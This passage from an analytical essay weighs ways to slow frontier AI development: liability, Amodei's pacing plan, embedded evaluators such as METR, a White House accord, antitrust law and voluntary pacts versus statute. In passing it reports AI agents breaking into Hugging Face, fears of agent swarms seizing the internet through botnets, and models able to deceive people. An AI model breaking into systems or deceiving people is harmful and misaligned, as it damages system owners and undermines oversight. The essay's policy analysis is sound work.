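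Legal liability makes a company pay for some of the harm it causes. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company warns investors of lawsuits over harm from its models. The threat of lawsuits is most useful against moderate harm that victims can trace to one product. It stops working once the damage exceeds what the company can pay. If a catastrophe did $1 trillion of damage, Anthropic's cash and short-term investments would cover about an eighth of it, and a disaster ten times as bad would cost the company no more.

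An insurer could reward safety by charging careful developers less, as car insurers do with good drivers. But it needs a long record of accidents to set such prices, and frontier AI has only a short one. It would also have to cap its payouts, so insurance suits claims over hacked customers and faulty software better than the catastrophes that frontier safety rules are meant to prevent.

Reputation matters a good deal to a company that markets itself as careful. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic's risk factors include even Amodei's personal reputation. But the public may not distinguish between developers. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic tells investors a serious incident "involving any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry and bring sweeping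 regulation. A careful company can suffer for a careless rival's accident, however much it spends on its own safety. This weakens its incentive to be careful alone and gives it a selfish reason to want rules for everyone else.

### Binding the competitors too

Companies still restrain themselves voluntarily despite competition, but only for short periods or on conditions that depend on their rivals. The market objection is therefore weak against a pause of a few weeks after an accident, but strong against relying on one company to stop by itself for many months, because the two companies that talk most about safety have both written exceptions into their policies that depend on what competitors do.

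For that kind of restraint, the objection supports a law. Anthropic's policy recommends that outside bodies judge the safety of all relevant frontier developers, possibly through national regulation. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Anton Leicht argues that if even one major developer refuses to slow down, "we still face almost as much risk", so the government would have to write any agreed limits into law. Companies might also agree on limits among themselves, but they would most need the participation of the developer that refused.

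Companies would still face pressure to weaken safety rules if those rules were set by law. A company with hundreds of billions of dollars in fixed commitments has a strong incentive to lobby for a weak law, or for a lenient interpretation of a strong one. But it would have to persuade lawmakers and officials in a process that its critics can also join, whereas it can change its own policy whenever its board agrees.

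An American law would bind Anthropic's closest rivals, OpenAI and Google, though not Chinese companies. In November, OpenAI and Google were within five points of Anthropic on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best Chinese model was 18 points behind. A law requiring disclosure, an audit or a 30-day test would thus remove the advantage that a company's closest competitors could gain by skipping these steps.

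By contrast, a long slowdown or a moratorium that bound only American companies would leave the whole American industry holding back while a less careful competitor set the pace, which is the position Anthropic fears for itself.

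## Can companies slow down together without a law?

A company that won't slow down alone might do so if its rivals promised to slow down too. Amodei proposed such an arrangement in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. The part that companies have begun to carry out, letting in outside evaluators, is closer to a voluntary audit than to a coordinated slowdown.

### What Amodei proposed

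Two developments that summer had changed Amodei's mind. AI was helping to build its own successors, which made progress much faster, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior. Today's models can deceive people and attack computers, so researchers can study those faults directly. He wrote that they could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm that they had,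 not to stop training.

His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer lets outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals.
2. **Industry coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
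3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones and find ways to check compliance.

An industry agreement could set checkpoints for AI development. In an example from *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, once a model could exploit software flaws at a certain rate of success, its developer would have to meet set alignment requirements before developing it further. Companies could also agree to limit the computing power they use for training, or their use of AI to build better AI. The embedded evaluators would check whether each company was keeping to the limits.

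### One plan for two objections

The plan addresses the market objection by slowing all the main American rivals at once, so that none loses customers to another by being careful. To address the China objection, it slows them only as much as the American lead allows. Amodei wants to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible" to give them room to slow down, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. He therefore asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers outside China, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

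Amodei had reasoned this way in an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. He called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed down "absolutely correct". He suggested using export controls to create a lead, so that a country two years ahead might spend six months of that lead on safety.

The American lead over China in 2026 is about six to eight months, and a quarter of that, the share in his example, is two months at most. The extra year he hopes for is longer than the whole lead, so unless China slowed down too, American companies would fall behind before they had finished the safety work.

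Chinese AI companies might slow down if American ones did, even without agreeing to. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December, estimates that China is six to seven months behind the US but would be 13 to 14 months behind if its companies couldn't follow American ones so closely. Chinese companies train on the answers of American models, copy methods that already work and use similar training data. The article calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. If American developers held each new model back for another six months, Chinese developers would have six months' less progress to learn from, and the gap might hardly change.

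Limits on computing power would slow American companies more. Scott Alexander equates a tenfold increase in compute with one to two years of progress. At that rate, halving American training compute would set them back about four to seven months. ChinaTalk expects such limits to shrink America's lead over China but probably not eliminate it.

Even if American companies could stop all drafting, a one-year delay would leave them only a month or two ahead, and a two-year delay would put China ahead. Drafting is also a stronger argument for delaying releases than for slowing development, and delaying releases would not address Amodei's fear of AI that improves itself inside a company's laboratory.

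The two answers conflict over chip export controls, which protect an industry slowdown but make Beijing distrust a global one. Washington could offer to ease the controls in return for limits it could check. Amodei leaves little room for that trade, because he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the United States should seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". Chen's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI* reports that Amodei told CBS News the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China didn't slow down.

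### Who joined

The idea had support inside the companies before Amodei's essay. In July, more than 1,300 employees from every American frontier developer signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan recommend preparing now for a possible slowdown, through measures that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated. They work at the Institute for Progress, the think tank behind Alexander's chip projections.

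Altman endorsed Amodei's call the day the essay came out and promised that OpenAI would give outside evaluators the same kind of access. Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

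Mark Zuckerberg did not join them. In mid-September he implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, according to *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). OpenAI had already called for mandatory national safety rules three days before the essay, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

Trump rejected a slowdown but offered the companies a milder agreement. On 29 September, he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, and to make sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee would check that these controls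 worked.

The accord is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor and no single testing method. The companies agreed to meet to set standards, and the text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step". He could sign without changing his mind, because none of the four commitments limits how fast a company develops AI.

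### Are the evaluators in place?

By 15 October, Anthropic had given six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' internal design. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can black out narrowly defined details, but METR can then object in public without revealing them. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought much more control over what evaluators could publish.

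Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. In October, UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reported that METR was the only evaluator with the highest level of access, and still described OpenAI's plan as a promise. In November, thezvi wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies had let evaluators in but had not given them full employee access, in order to protect their intellectual property.

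The slowdown itself is less evident. On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, and METR thought the pace could increase further. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that METR was already doing this assessment when Amodei published his essay, so the assessment is a poor test of whether he has kept his word. The report came from a separate project that began before METR's staff moved in. Anthropic blacked out the causes of the acceleration, partly because disclosing them might help others go faster.

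Companies would also have to agree on how to measure speed. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI suggested a way in November by publishing how the perplexity of its models had changed over time and asking others to do the same. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. A pact could limit how fast perplexity falls. But perplexity misses most of what a model gains later from reinforcement learning, and companies can compare their figures only if they test on the same text and count tokens in the same way.

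### The antitrust problem

An industry agreement to slow down might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. But if competitors simply agree to fix prices or limit output, the agreement is illegal "per se", whatever its benefits.

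Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pact to slow AI as a limit on output, and doubts that any safety argument would then succeed. Companies would be in a stronger legal position if they promised to invest jointly in safety research while each set its own development schedule, but that would no longer be an agreement to slow down.

Courts have ruled against agreements between competitors despite their good intentions. The firm cites a 1978 case in which a society of engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the claim that competition itself was the danger. In 1990 it ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. AI companies could reply that they were setting a safety standard, which courts usually judge by the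 rule of reason, but no court has ruled on an agreement among AI companies to slow down.

Regulators also have reason to distrust competitors who agree about the pace of technology. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research program to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust better than the law required. AI companies would be delaying technology that might endanger the public rather than technology that protects it, but officials would still have to determine which kind of delay an agreement would cause.

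The FTC, which enforces both antitrust and consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry concerned AI safety and had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so it can't have been a response to Amodei's essay. But a company under investigation has an extra reason to avoid private deals with its rivals.

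### Ways around it

The legally safest course is for each company to make its own commitments. Anthropic did so with evaluators, and OpenAI followed without any contract between them. Amodei also asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he says those companies soon take an interest in the practices. This approach suits precautions that cost little. Before an expensive slowdown, a company wants to know that its rivals will do the same, and "we will slow down if you do" begins to sound like an invitation to collude, which the FTC has treated as illegal even when the rival didn't accept.

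The government could bring the companies together to set standards. thezvi, in *AI #188*, reads the accord as permission for the companies to meet and agree on safety standards. Approval from the White House doesn't change the law, though. In the 1940 Socony-Vacuum case, oil companies accused of propping up prices said officials had known about their scheme and gone along with it. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because they hadn't obtained approval in the way Congress had set out. Companies can probably agree on testing methods under the accord, but a joint limit on speed would be much riskier.

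The companies could also describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask for a review letter stating whether it intends to sue. A favorable letter would remove the most immediate threat. But the department could later change its mind, and the letter would not stop a lawsuit by a state or a customer. A customer who wins an antitrust case can collect three times its losses.

A statutory exemption from antitrust law would give companies the most protection. In a footnote to his September essay, Amodei asked for "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already guarantees that courts will judge joint research under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to actual losses. Holland & Knight calls this protection partial. The Act suits a shared safety laboratory better than an agreement to slow development.

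The Defense Production Act goes further by letting the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defense. Companies that follow these agreements have a defense against antitrust claims. The government used the Act in 2020 so that companies could coordinate supplies of medical equipment. A president who wanted an AI slowdown might use it too, but Trump does not want one. Congress could also pass a new antitrust exemption, but if it were willing to do that, it might as well write the limits themselves into law.

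### A cartel in the name of safety?

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that slowing down would enrich Anthropic and other established companies, and that heavy rules would "strangle new companies in the cradle".

A cartel raises its profits by producing less and charging more. A pact to limit training could also raise profits, because each company would spend less on new models while customers kept paying for the old ones. Anthropic would save less than this suggests, since it can't cancel most of its cloud commitments. A pact on development also wouldn't stop companies from competing on price, as OpenAI did with its November price cut. The pact would still favor whichever company was ahead when it began. The companies could make abuse harder by publishing the terms, setting an end date and not discussing prices or customers.

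Evaluation costs give some idea of the danger to newcomers. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluators who will work inside Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic's share is $200 million a year, or about 0.3 percent of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. A startup with $100 million in revenue would have to spend twice its revenue to match that. A law that required the same spending of everyone would close the market to small companies. California and New York avoid this by placing their heaviest duties only on developers above a revenue threshold, and a voluntary pact places no duties on a newcomer that stays out. The objection is therefore a good argument for revenue thresholds, but only a weak argument against binding rules in general.

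Critics also worry that evaluators will serve the companies' interests, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. The American Conservative points out that METR has received funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. In September more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, asked in a joint letter that evaluators have no other significant business with frontier developers and take no payment that depends on their findings. Anthropic pays Accenture directly but says the money should eventually come from pooled or government funds.

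Even a fully independent evaluator would lack enforcement power. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can publish a damning report about Anthropic, but it can't stop a training run.

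### Cheats and outsiders

A company could join a pact and secretly break it. A simple model shows how quickly the others would have to find out. Suppose every member earns 1 a month while the pact lasts. A cheat earns 1 + *b* until the evaluators catch it after *k* months. The pact then collapses, and the cheat earns only 1 − *c* a month from then on. Let δ be the value the company places on a dollar next month compared with a dollar now. Its total gain from cheating is *b*(1 − δ^*k*)/(1 − δ), and its later loss is *c*δ^*k*/(1 − δ). Cheating doesn't pay if

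δ^*k* ≥ *b*/(*b* + *c*).

If the monthly gain *b* equals the monthly loss *c* and δ is 0.9, the evaluators have about six and a half months to catch the cheat. If *b* is three times *c* at the same δ, they have less than three months. They have less than two months if *b* and *c* are equal but δ is only 0.7. A company's δ could be that low if it expects AI to improve itself so fast that the next few months will decide everything. That expectation makes companies want a pact, but it also makes the pact more fragile.

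Evaluators who can see training records might well notice a large secret run within two months. Employees might also report one, since many of them signed the July letter. Rival companies would have to rely on the evaluators' word, because no company will show competitors its methods, and antitrust law gives companies another reason not to.

A developer that never joins a voluntary slowdown can openly carry on, benefit from the others' caution and take their customers. Amodei acknowledges this problem, and The American Conservative quotes him as writing that regulation is the most effective way to slow down because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

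Open-weight developers are the hardest to include, because the strongest are Chinese. They are about four months behind the leaders. If the leaders stopped, these developers might catch up in that time, or later without new American models to learn from. A pact among the leading American companies could last a few months without them, but hardly the year or two that Amodei wants.

### A pact or a statute

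| | Voluntary pact | Federal statute |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Companies that choose to join | All developers above a threshold under American jurisdiction, but not those that operate only in China |
| Checking | Evaluators the companies choose, with access the companies set | Officials or licensed auditors with a legal right to information |
| Penalties | Bad publicity, or the collapse of the pact | Fines and orders to stop |
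| Durability | Any member can leave at any time | Lasts until Congress changes it, though an administration can neglect enforcement |
| Antitrust risk | High for joint limits on speed | Low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |
| Time to start | Weeks | Possibly years |

The pact's clear advantage is speed. METR's staff were working inside Anthropic within five weeks of Amodei's essay, while the FRONTIER Act had still not had a hearing four months after its introduction. Early arrangements like this also let companies and evaluators find out what access an inspector needs before lawmakers decide what to require.

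A statute can still fail if companies comply only on paper. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and keeps its own Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. He doubts that lawmakers can write a reporting duty that a determined company couldn't game. Evaluators inside the company would make gaming harder, so a statute and inside evaluators work better together.

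Amodei now wants both coordination between companies and a law. In November he proposed a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement and to pace frontier development more generally. States could go further in most areas, and companies would remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Thezvi quotes him as saying that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".
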